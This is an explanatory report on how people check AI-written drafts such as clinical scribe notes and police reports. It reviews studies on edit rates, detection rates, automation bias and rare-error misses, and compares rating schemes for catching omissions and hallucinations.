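# Getting people to check AI-written text: ratings, required edits, spot-checks and other methods

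## What checking an AI draft involves and how it is measured

Hospitals, police forces, law firms and other organisations use AI systems to write drafts of documents, on the condition that a person approves the text before anyone relies on it. This person, the reviewer, must approve, correct or reject the draft. The draft should agree with its source material, such as a recording, a patient's record or a court decision. Checking means comparing the draft with the source material or with what the reviewer independently knows. Superficial review means approving the draft after little or no checking. The two are hard to distinguish from the outside because both end with an approved document.

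### From the recording to the record

Many clinics, for example, now use AI scribes, which listen to a visit and write the note. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of the technology for dentists, divides the process into five steps. A microphone picks up the conversation. Speech-recognition software turns the sound into a transcript that labels who spoke. A large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to predict the next word, writes a draft note from the transcript and sometimes from the patient's existing record. The clinician reviews and approves the draft. The approved text goes into the electronic health record.

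Errors can enter during transcription or summarization. O'Kane and colleagues describe a speech-recognition system that changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied errors in finished drafts by running three commercial scribes on the same 142 recorded, simulated or scripted consultations and comparing the resulting 565 notes with the transcripts. One scribe changed Cetraben, a skin cream, to cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. Two of the scribes included physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls.

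The clinician's review is the safeguard against such errors entering the patient's record. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells health organisations to ensure that users review and approve any output before further action. According to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026), clinicians must also check and correct the output before adding it to the record, and they remain fully responsible for its accuracy. Regulation also relies on this review. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* confirms that some products that only transcribe, summarise or draft for a clinician's review fall outside medical device regulation.

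Sorin and Klang (2026) point out in *AI Scribe Safety* that after a clinician signs a note, other people and other AI tools copy, summarise and code its contents, so a small error can compound across the patient's record.

Products differ in how long they keep the audio, and O'Kane and colleagues report a preference for automatic deletion where appropriate, for privacy. By the time the clinician opens the draft, they may have only a transcript and their own memory of the visit to check it against, or just their memory.

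### Reading, comparing, correcting and approving

People use the word "review" for four different acts, and a reviewer can do some of them without the others.

Reading means going through the draft without consulting anything else. It catches errors that look wrong on the page. In one of the notes Fox and colleagues examined, a scribe recorded the patient's temperature as 13.7°C, which any clinician who read the line would question. Reading would not reveal that cetirizine was an error, because it is a real drug that a doctor might well have prescribed.

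Comparing requires checking the draft against the source material in both directions. The reviewer checks whether anyone said each thing stated in the draft, which exposes the cetirizine. The reviewer also looks for each important thing that someone said and checks that the draft includes it. Only this second check exposes omissions. In another of the consultations, the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note didn't mention them, although the clinician was prescribing a drug. O'Kane and colleagues suggest that omissions are particularly hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

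Correcting means changing the text. It often follows from comparing, but a clinician may also rewrite sentences for style without comparing anything, or notice a small error and leave it.

Approving a draft means clicking or signing to release it. The software has to record that approval to work, but it has no similar way to record a comparison a reviewer makes mentally, so the usual measures of review are mostly indirect.

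### What the usual measures can show

**Review time** is how long the reviewer spends on a draft, and the figure depends on when timing starts and stops. Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated*, used logs from a Swedish health-care provider to measure the time from the clinician's first edit to the last. The median was 93 seconds. This measure leaves out any reading before the first edit and includes time when the window was open but idle. A clinician who compared every line with the conversation and found nothing to change would have no recorded review time. Sanmark and colleagues set aside 138,196 of 376,596 notes because the logs contained no edits, and they could not tell whether clinicians had accepted those notes unchanged, edited them later in the record system or discarded them.

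*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) measured review time from when a note came back to the physician until it was signed. The median was 23 hours and 25 minutes and the longest was 146 days, so the figure largely measures waiting. A long review time is therefore little evidence of careful checking, but a very short one can show that a note wasn't properly checked, since nobody can compare a long note with a conversation in four seconds.

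**Edit rate** is the number of words added, deleted or replaced, divided by the number of words in the final text. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) got edit rates from the vendor of an AI scribe that physicians were trying out at the University of California, Davis. The median was 9.0%, and physicians left 143 of 960 notes unedited. Individual physicians' average edit rates ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

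The edit rate counts changed words, regardless of their meaning. In a 300-word note, changing "cetirizine" back to "Cetraben" replaces one word and gives an edit rate of 0.3%. Replacing all 60 words of a correct paragraph with the physician's preferred phrasing gives 20% but corrects no errors. A rate of zero can mean that the draft was perfect or that nobody read it. Taylor and colleagues propose tracking the rate over time for signs that physicians have become less vigilant. This seems reasonable, but better drafts would also lower the rate.

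**A quality rating** is a score that a person gives a draft, for accuracy or usefulness, for example. It can reflect only the errors that the rater noticed. When physicians in the Davis pilot rated 356 drafts from their own visits, they reported omissions in 18% of them, a figure that excludes any omissions they overlooked. O'Kane and colleagues found that ratings of clinical notes did not consistently correspond to clinical safety, and that raters scored organisation and readability higher than accuracy.

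**Detection rate** is the share of the errors present that the reviewer finds. It is the only one of the four measures that counts errors caught. It takes more work to measure than the others, because somebody has to know which errors were there. Researchers can make a fresh transcript of the recording and compare the draft with it, or they can insert the errors themselves, a method some educators also propose for training.

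It is hard to establish which errors a draft contains. Zhou and colleagues had two people independently mark errors in a subset of 33 notes, and each missed about a fifth of the errors the other had marked. Fox and colleagues had AI models confirm or reject possible errors under different instructions. On the same candidates, the same model confirmed 9.3% under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. Any detection rate therefore needs a statement of what counted as an error. It also needs a figure for correct text that the reviewer wrongly changed or rejected, because a reviewer who rejected every draft would have a detection rate of 100%.

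### How many errors get through

The number of errors that reach the record depends on the drafts and the reviewers together:

errors released = drafts × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

In the simplest version, the error rate is the share of drafts that contain an error, and the detection rate is the share of those faulty drafts that reviewers catch and fix. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 drafts and 5% are faulty. Reviewers who catch 60% of the 50 faulty drafts release the other 20. If a better model cuts the error rate to 2%, but reviewers relax because they see fewer mistakes and catch only 20%, they release 16 of the 20 faulty drafts.

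| Situation (1,000 drafts) | Faulty drafts | Caught | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% error rate, 60% detection | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 2% error rate, 60% detection | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 2% error rate, 20% detection | 20 | 4 | 16 |

The better model alone would have reduced the number released from 20 to 8. With the relaxed reviewers it is 16, so most of the gain is lost. If they stopped checking altogether, it would be 20, the same as with the old model.

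An organisation that counts only corrections cannot tell how many faulty drafts its reviewers miss. If they correct four drafts in a thousand, the error rate could be 2%, with reviewers catching one faulty draft in five and leaving 16 in circulation, or 0.4%, with reviewers catching them all. To find out which, the organisation has to measure its reviewers' detection rate.

The percentages in the table are invented, and real error rates may be much higher. Fox and colleagues found at least one confirmed error in 31.3% of notes under their strict standard. Their scribes had no access to patient records, and the rate falls to 24.8% if made-up names and dates that a record might have prevented are excluded. At that rate, reviewers who catch 60% of faulty notes would still release about 99 per thousand notes. The formula also counts a wrong drug the same as a wrong date, and it assumes that reviewers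 introduce no new errors while fixing old ones.

### A case where review worked

Human review can remove most of the serious errors from a draft. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of notes made by speech-recognition software, in which review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. People other than the physicians did most of the reviewing.

Zhou and colleagues studied 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016 at two American health-care organisations. A pharmacy or medical student typed an accurate transcript of each note, replaying the recording at different speeds. Annotators then compared that transcript with three versions of the note: the software's raw output, the text after a professional medical transcriptionist edited it, and the text the physician signed. An error was clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted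 the note and so affect the patient's care. The percentages are shares of notes with at least one clinically significant error.

| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Raw speech recognition | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 of 217 (14.7%) | 41 |
| Signed by the physician | 17 of 217 (7.8%) | 21 |

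The transcriptionists reduced the total number of errors by 91%, and the physicians then roughly halved what was left. These are net changes, because the totals do not separate errors fixed from errors added. Most of the reduction therefore came from people whose job was editing transcripts, whereas an AI scribe's draft normally goes straight to the clinician. Zhou and colleagues warned in 2018 that leaving all the editing to clinicians might increase errors if they could not review their notes adequately.

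Transcriptionists marked unintelligible passages with blanks and question marks for the physician to fill in, and 16 of the signed notes still had them. In three of those, the missing word was clinically significant. Physicians did edit the notes, though. They made stylistic changes to 71 of the 217 notes and added information to 59.

It is unclear how far the result applies to AI scribes. A dictated note should match what the physician said, and many recognition errors look odd on the page, such as "cereal" for "serial". A scribe's draft is a fluent summary, and checking it includes judging whether the model left out something important.

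### What studies of AI scribes have not measured

Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) argue in *From authoring to editing* that relying on a physician to catch an AI scribe's errors makes sense only if the physician is competent at reviewing and actually reviews the notes. In their view, the published evidence addresses neither condition. Studies of scribes in use have concentrated on time and burden. The largest they discuss followed 8,581 clinicians at five academic health centres, where those who adopted a scribe saved an average of 13 minutes in the record system per eight scheduled hours. In a pilot at Yale, 47 trainees reported a lower mental workload. Neither result shows whether anyone caught the errors. Raka and colleagues worry most about trainees, who are still learning what they need to know to review notes, and they found no study of whether the notes trainees sign are accurate.

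Other recent work fits the description. Sanmark and colleagues measured editing time, stress and clinicians' sense of being present with patients. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a 2026 study of a network of emergency departments, did not directly assess accuracy, omissions or invented content. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026), in *AI Scribes*, call safety the urgent unanswered question about the technology. Fox and colleagues counted errors, but only in the drafts, and they say the obvious next step is to study which errors signing clinicians catch.

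*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* audited 50 AI drafts and found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed it, and the least experienced left it in. One error is too few to estimate how often physicians catch fabrications.

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested physicians on AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, some of which contained errors. According to epocrates' summary, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, yet 75% of participants considered the drafts safe. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed two thirds of the faulty messages on average. The rate may well differ for visit notes. With a detection rate of one third, the reviewers in the first row of the worked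 example would release about 33 faulty drafts instead of 20.

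## Why people approve drafts without checking them

The physicians in Biro and colleagues' test missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, though they did not have a heavy load. According to PC Med Project, the test involved 20 primary care physicians and 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Epocrates reports that 80% of the physicians agreed that the drafts reduced their cognitive workload. Checking is cognitive work too, so some of that reduction may have come from checking less.

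Researchers have tested several explanations for why people approve work without checking it, but often on tasks other than reviewing drafts. Some of the best experiments used mammograms, mazes or job applications, and how far their results apply to written drafts is partly a matter of judgement.

### Polished writing

Typos and abbreviations are a sign that a text is unfinished. A language model removes them whether or not the ideas are good. Researchers at Atlassian, a software company, suspected that this "AI polish" makes readers less likely to notice flaws, and tested this in an experiment.

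In one experiment, 950 office workers evaluated a colleague's proposal for reducing the number of IT support tickets. The analysis excluded suspicious responses, leaving 903. The proposal had two deliberate flaws: it set up a self-help website with no plan for getting employees to use it, and it measured success by visits to the website instead of by a fall in tickets. Each person saw a randomly chosen version of the proposal, which was either unpolished, AI-polished, or AI-polished with the words "Status: Early Draft" and a request for feedback.

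Reviewers of the polished version were 22% less likely to flag the missing adoption plan and 15% less likely to flag the wrong measure of success. Atlassian published these relative drops without the detection rates, so their practical size is hard to judge. A 22% drop could be from 50% to 39%, or from 10% to about 8%. Yet the same reviewers spent 62% more time on the proposal and read it 31% more slowly. They were also 18% less willing to give feedback, and more likely to think that the author had worked hard and that the draft was final.

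Atlassian reports that the label almost entirely removed the effect. The share of reviewers who considered the draft highly finished fell from 37% to 21%, and their willingness to criticise returned to the level for the unpolished version. The label did not lower reviewers' opinion of the author's effort, which 69% rated as high, against 64% without the label. But the label came with an explicit request for feedback, which may have caused the change. Each person also saw only one document, so the experiment cannot show whether a label keeps working once every draft has one.

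Detection fell steeply among entry-level staff and people under 30, but hardly changed among managers and people over 45. Atlassian ran the study itself and used a language model to code the written answers. The two flaws in the test text were errors of reasoning, which an attentive reader could find without source material, unlike a swapped drug name.

*The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (Cekini, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI text is slower to read, since slower reading might by itself encourage skimming. It compared 496 news articles with a language model's rewrites of them. Nobody read the texts for the study. Instead, the researchers predicted reading times with a model trained on recordings of people's eye movements. The AI text was predicted to take 233.4 milliseconds per word and the human text 229.9, an average increase of 1.57%. Because the rewrites were shorter,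 the predicted total time fell by 1.19%, from about 117 seconds to 116. The AI text had longer and rarer words, but each word was easier to predict from the ones before it.

These differences are much smaller than Atlassian's 31%. They are also smaller than the model's typical error on a single text, about 15 milliseconds per word, although random errors partly cancel out over hundreds of pairs. Reading speed therefore looks like a poor explanation for superficial review. The study did not measure whether anyone would catch an error.

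### Deference to a suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this bias in 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a standard score for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

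| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The study compared how radiologists did with right and wrong suggestions, so it does not show how well they would have done with none. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that the readings had no consequences for patients.

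In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both cases.

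Both experiments tested suggested categories or marks on an image, not text. The radiologists could also see the image when they deferred to the suggestions. A clinician who approves a note accepts whole paragraphs at once and may have no recording to check them against, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for written drafts.

Sánchez describes a randomised trial that comes closer to written drafts. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Some received a language model's ordinary advice on six cases, while others received advice with serious errors added to three of them. The physicians who saw the errors reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped, but the course did not fully protect the physicians from the errors.

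Deference may have little to do with whether advice comes from a machine. In another experiment that Sánchez discusses, physicians received the same wrong advice labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### Errors that seldom appear

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it seldom appears. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and Wolfe and colleagues first examined it in 2005. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that people missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that later studies found the effect in trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers, and describes it as hard to reduce. Players of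 a screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, attributed many misses of rare targets to hasty answers, which people catch if they can correct them. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, pointed to drifting attention instead, after an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. An "undo" button might therefore help a reviewer who clicked too fast, but not one whose attention had drifted.

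Looking for a known object in a picture is quite different from checking a note for an error nobody has described in advance. It is also unclear how rare errors in drafts are. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites rates of 1.47% for invented content and 3.45% for omissions in AI clinical summaries, and argues that errors this rare can escape attention when items are checked one by one. At 1.47%, a reviewer would encounter one invention in about 68 cases. But Fox and colleagues confirmed at least one error in nearly a third of the scribe notes they examined.

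*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an experiment Dell'Acqua ran before language models wrote office documents, tested whether better AI makes people less careful. He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess applicants' mathematical ability from 44 job applications each. Some recruiters had no AI. The others received recommendations that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always, and they knew roughly how reliable their AI was. Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds per application. Those with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer, while those with the 85% AI took about as long as those with none.

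The difference in accuracy is much less clear. The groups with the 75% and 85% AI did not differ significantly in how often they made the right decision. The group with the 75% AI did better only on a score that also counted the recruiters' confidence, and only marginally. Dell'Acqua estimates that recruiters with the 85% AI made the right decision roughly 74% of the time, so they would have done better to accept every recommendation.

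Recent tests with language models show that people can miss errors even when errors are common. In Biro and colleagues' test, 22% of the drafts were faulty. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked a language-model system's assessments of teaching videos, and about a quarter of their ratings concerned planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct assessments. Reviewers may well do worse when errors are rare, but tests with a single error rate cannot show how much worse.

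*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) varied the stated error rate, although its reviewers were AI models, not people. A Claude model checked short business briefs and could look up each of nine figures in the companies' filings. In one part of the test, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When told the true rate, the model let no wrong figures through. When told the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of all briefs still contained a wrong figure after review. The model corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it. The remaining errors were therefore all due to not looking, which tests on people seldom separate from looking and failing to notice.

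### What checking costs the reviewer

The prompt in Lijo's test put a price on each option: three minutes for a lookup and ten hours for an error that got through. A human reviewer faces a similar choice, usually without the figures. Checking a draft pays for the reviewer only if

error rate × detection rate × personal loss from a missed error > time spent checking

Assume the 5% error rate and 60% detection rate from the earlier worked example, and that a missed error takes the reviewer an average of 60 minutes to deal with. A check then saves the reviewer an average of 0.05 × 0.60 × 60 = 1.8 minutes of later work. If the check takes four minutes, a reviewer who thinks only of their own time will skip it. If the same error creates 600 minutes of work for the organisation in complaints, repeat appointments and legal work, the check saves the organisation an average of 18 minutes.

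| Who bears the loss | Loss per missed error | Value of a check at a 5% error rate | Error rate above which a 4-minute check pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | 60 minutes | 1.8 minutes | 11.1% |
| Organisation | 600 minutes | 18 minutes | 1.1% |

At error rates between 1.1% and 11.1%, the organisation wants drafts checked, but the reviewer has no personal reason to check them. This is because most missed errors take up none of the reviewer's time. If one missed error in 50 comes back to the reviewer and takes 50 hours to sort out, the reviewer loses an average of one hour per missed error.

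The inequality treats a check as all or nothing. Lijo's model lets the reviewer decide how long to look. If an error is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. Each further minute therefore adds less than the one before. Let q be the error rate, R the minutes needed to fix an error and c the minutes lost if it gets through. The reviewer should stop when another minute of looking saves less than a minute of expected loss, which gives

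best checking time = κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

When a draft's error rate is below the threshold q†, the best checking time is zero. In Lijo's example, κ is 5, R is 10 and the loss c is 600 minutes, so q† is about 0.85%. The best checking time for drafts with a 5% error rate is then about nine minutes. If c is instead the reviewer's own loss of 60 minutes, q† rises to 10%, and the best checking time for the same drafts is zero.

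In the model, as long as the AI's error rate is above q† and the reviewer knows it, the share of drafts released with an error stays at q†. A better AI shortens the review, but the finished documents become more accurate only once the AI is good enough to make checking unnecessary.

People do respond to how much effort checking takes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies with 731 participants, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Overreliance, measured as how often people accepted a wrong answer, fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers and when they made the AI's explanations easier to check. Explanations made no difference on easy mazes, but reduced overreliance on harder ones, where they saved a lot of effort. The paper concludes that overreliance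 is partly a strategic choice. That is encouraging for methods that make checking easier, and for forcing questions, which prevent people from approving without any effort. However, a maze is much easier to verify than a clinical note.

Lijo reanalyses an experiment in which management consultants were given a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and some guidance on using it took 26.2 minutes, and 60.0% were right. Lijo calculates that working this way saves time overall only if a wrong answer takes less than about 47 minutes to fix. The consultants may have trusted the model too much, or they may have had little to lose in an experiment. It isn't possible to tell which from the published data.

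Finding an error also means having to fix it. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of AI-drafted replies that drew on 146,000 conversations between patients and physicians. The researchers report that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than they would writing the reply themselves. There is often little time to spare. In the largest scribe study that Raka and colleagues discuss, clinicians saved 13 minutes, and an extra four-minute check on four notes would use that up.

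### Omissions

Omissions leave nothing on the page for a reviewer to question, and they are common. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI clinical notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of all errors.

Fox, who works for an AI evaluation company, and colleagues tested whether other language models could find omissions. They took accurate notes, removed one known fact from some and added or altered a fact in others, and compared the models' scores for the flawed and intact versions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the models' ability to tell the versions apart was between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered facts, but between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions. The researchers think this is because the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check.

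Detection improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, but the more sensitive of two such methods still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. Neither method worked for facts that the original note had stated twice. If the examination section loses a finding but the conclusion still mentions it, the note seems complete.

People probably have the same difficulty. To notice that something is missing, a reviewer has to remember what belongs in the draft or read all of the source material. Reading it all takes longer than looking up one doubtful sentence, so the check is less worthwhile.

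Direct evidence on people is mixed. Fox and colleagues point out that physicians in Biro and colleagues' test caught omissions about as often as factual errors. Neither rate was good, as epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 participants did not deal adequately with the errors. The test used only four faulty drafts, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two rates. The drafts were also replies to single messages, which have less to leave out than notes of whole consultations.

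Two other experiments suggest that people find it harder to notice what an AI has missed. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 51% of planted false positives and 40% of planted false negatives. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. The readers found a median of 71% of the cancers the AI missed when they worked unaided, but 39% when they had its prompts. They seem to have taken the lack of a mark as a sign that there was nothing to find, even with the image in front of them. The study was small, and its organisers had deliberately included many AI errors.

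### When light review makes sense

If drafts are nearly always right, checking each one wastes time, and a reviewer who skims them may be doing what a sensible manager would ask. In Dell'Acqua's study, for example, recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI made the results worse by using their own judgement.

This defence of light review holds when the error rate is too low for checking to be worthwhile, counting the loss to everyone an error affects and not just to the reviewer. With the figures in the table, that threshold is 1.1%. The organisation also has to know that its error rate is below the threshold. Lijo shows that to be 95% confident, it must examine a number of drafts equal to roughly three divided by the threshold, and find no errors. For 1.1%, that means about 270 drafts of the same kind. In Lijo's own test, the drafting model made no errors in 140 briefs, which was enough to put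 its error rate below 2.1%. Checking would have been worthwhile only above 4.5%, so the review could safely have stopped.

Overestimating an AI's reliability does more harm than underestimating it. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is loses 33.5 minutes per draft when the error rate is above about 8.5%, with the extra errors counted as lost time. A reviewer who thinks it is ten times less reliable than it is loses about seven minutes.

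AI scribes are unlikely to be accurate enough yet to justify approving their drafts unchecked. Fox and colleagues' strict error rate of 31.3% is about 28 times the 1.1% threshold. Many of those errors would waste far less than 600 minutes. If the average error wasted only ten minutes, a four-minute check would take more time than it saved, even if 60% of drafts were faulty. But the largest group of errors Fox and colleagues found was missing or wrong information about allergies and medication, and one such error can harm a patient.

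## Short quality ratings

A reviewer with little to gain from checking a draft can approve it with one click. An organisation can easily ask for more by having the reviewer rate the draft or answer a few questions about it. To answer honestly, the reviewer has to form an opinion, which should require reading with some care. The answers also provide a record, so if reviewers report more omissions after a software update, for example, the organisation can investigate.

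A reviewer can pick four stars out of five after a glance, and the record will look the same as if they had read the text carefully. How useful a rating is therefore depends on what the reviewer is asked and whether they check the text before answering.

### A single overall score

In *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs*, Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a system that drafts police reports from body-camera audio. Most of them work for Axon, which makes the system. Users rated the drafts 4.46 out of 5 on average and said that the system saved them 21.93 minutes per report, or about 42% of the usual writing time. Officers evidently liked it, but neither figure measures how many errors the drafts contained or how many of them the officers caught. An officer may well give full marks to a draft that has the wrong street name because it saved 22 minutes of writing.

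Axon also had 24 experts blindly score 113 pairs of reports, with one report in each pair written using the system and the other without it. The reports written with the system scored higher for terminology (4.20 against 3.97) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75). The differences in completeness, neutrality and objectivity were not significant. The clear gains were therefore in how the reports read. This study did not count errors either.

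One problem is that an overall score mixes accuracy with other qualities. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) tested an AI scribe made by Suki, Palm's employer. Physicians and the AI each wrote notes from recordings of 97 visits, and other clinicians rated the notes without knowing which were the AI's. The AI notes averaged 4.20 out of 5 and the physicians' notes 4.25, and the raters preferred the AI note more often (47% against 39%). But on a separate yes-or-no question, they found invented content in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes.

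The average gave equal weight to ten qualities, including accuracy, organisation and brevity. If a note's accuracy score fell by one point, its average would fall by only 0.1.

People who give a text a single overall score seem to give little weight to accuracy too. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) scored 900 texts from 1 to 5. Most of the texts were AI-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A different group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. Refusing to do the task lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source material lowered it much less.

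### Questions about named errors

The obvious remedy is to ask people about specific errors. Hosking and colleagues found that when people answered the error questions before giving an overall score, the score matched the errors more closely. Some of this may come from people keeping their answers consistent, but it is a reason to put the specific questions first.

People can answer a question about errors without finding the errors. In a second experiment, the researchers told the AI models to write in different tones and then carefully checked a sample of the texts themselves. The crowdworkers had instructions to look up facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers found.

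| Instruction to the AI model | Texts with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every error the crowdworkers reported was real, they found only about a fifth of the faulty texts in the first row and less than a tenth in the last row. The assertive texts contained the most errors but drew the fewest complaints. These rates probably don't apply to clinical notes, because a physician knows far more about a patient than a crowdworker knows about a random news story. The effect of tone might still apply, since AI drafts tend to sound confident.

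Naming a type of error can help people find it. In *Less is More* (2022), 150 software developers reviewed human-written code to which the researchers had added two security flaws. One flaw wrote users' passwords to a log file, and the other was an outdated method of protecting passwords. Of the developers given no special instructions, 3% found the first flaw and 21% found the second. Of those told to look for security problems, 46% found the first and 61% found the second.

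Two other groups got the same instruction plus a checklist, and marked each item yes, no or "irrelevant". One list had 22 items and the other had only the seven relevant to the code. Neither group did significantly better than the developers who had only the instruction, although 32 of the 76 people with a checklist thought it had helped.

This experiment is more useful than most because it measured detection. It suggests that a form listing specific errors works mainly by showing reviewers what to look for, which an organisation could do without a form. However, each developer did only one review. After hundreds of drafts, a reviewer may have forgotten the instruction, and a form would at least repeat it.

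### The Davis pilot

Taylor and colleagues tried error-specific ratings on real AI drafts at Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians who had volunteered for the pilot used an AI scribe to create 7,545 notes. The team asked each physician to rate 20 drafts, ten on each of two days, in an online survey separate from the scribe. They rated 356 in total, or 4.7% of the notes.

The survey had four questions, one for each type of problem in the table below. A physician who answered yes then rated how much harm the error could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk). Entering the answers took a median of 38 seconds.

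| Problem | What the physician looked for | Drafts with the problem | Drafts where its severity was 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Information the physician would have included | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | Inaccurate content that nobody had discussed | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | Something from the visit that the AI got wrong or attributed to the wrong person | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
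| Bias | Content or gaps that could lead to unfair treatment of vulnerable patients | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Of the 356 drafts, 19 (5.3%) had at least one serious error, with a severity of 4 or 5, and some had more than one. One draft included an instruction for the patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another left out a CT scan that the physician had discussed. Omissions were the most common problem, but hallucinations were about twice as likely to be serious.

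A single overall score would not have shown any of this. The organisation now knows to warn physicians about omissions in particular, and it has examples to show them.

The counts leave out errors that physicians considered harmless. For instance, one draft contained advice about substance abuse that the physician had never given, and the physician rated the error's severity as 0. In the results, 0 also means "no concerns", so drafts with harmless errors can't be told apart from drafts with no errors.

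### How a dangerous draft can score three out of four

Taylor and colleagues combined the answers into one score. Each of the four components gets

component score = 1 − 0.2 × severity

and the four are added together, so that a draft with no concerns scores 4. One of the errors that physicians rated 5 was a false statement that the patient should continue their current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. Suppose the physician reported it as a hallucination and found nothing else wrong. That component scores 1 − 0.2 × 5 = 0 and the other three score 1 each, so the draft gets 3 out of 4.

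| Draft | Inclusion | Omission | Hallucination | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concerns | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.0 |
| One hallucination of severity 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.0 |
| One omission and one hallucination, both of severity 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 |

The draft with two moderate errors scores lower than the one with an error of the highest severity. This matters if a hospital uses the total to decide which drafts to look into. Only 11 drafts in the pilot scored below 3, so a hospital that followed up only those would have missed at least eight of the 19 drafts with a serious error. Sorting the drafts by their worst error would have put all 19 at the top of the list, with no extra work for the physicians.

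### Comparing the ratings with the edits

As the first section reported, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 of the 960 notes with edit data untouched. The lack of edits doesn't prove that nobody read those 143 notes, because physicians often saw nothing in a draft that worried them and gave 68% of the rated drafts the full 4.0.

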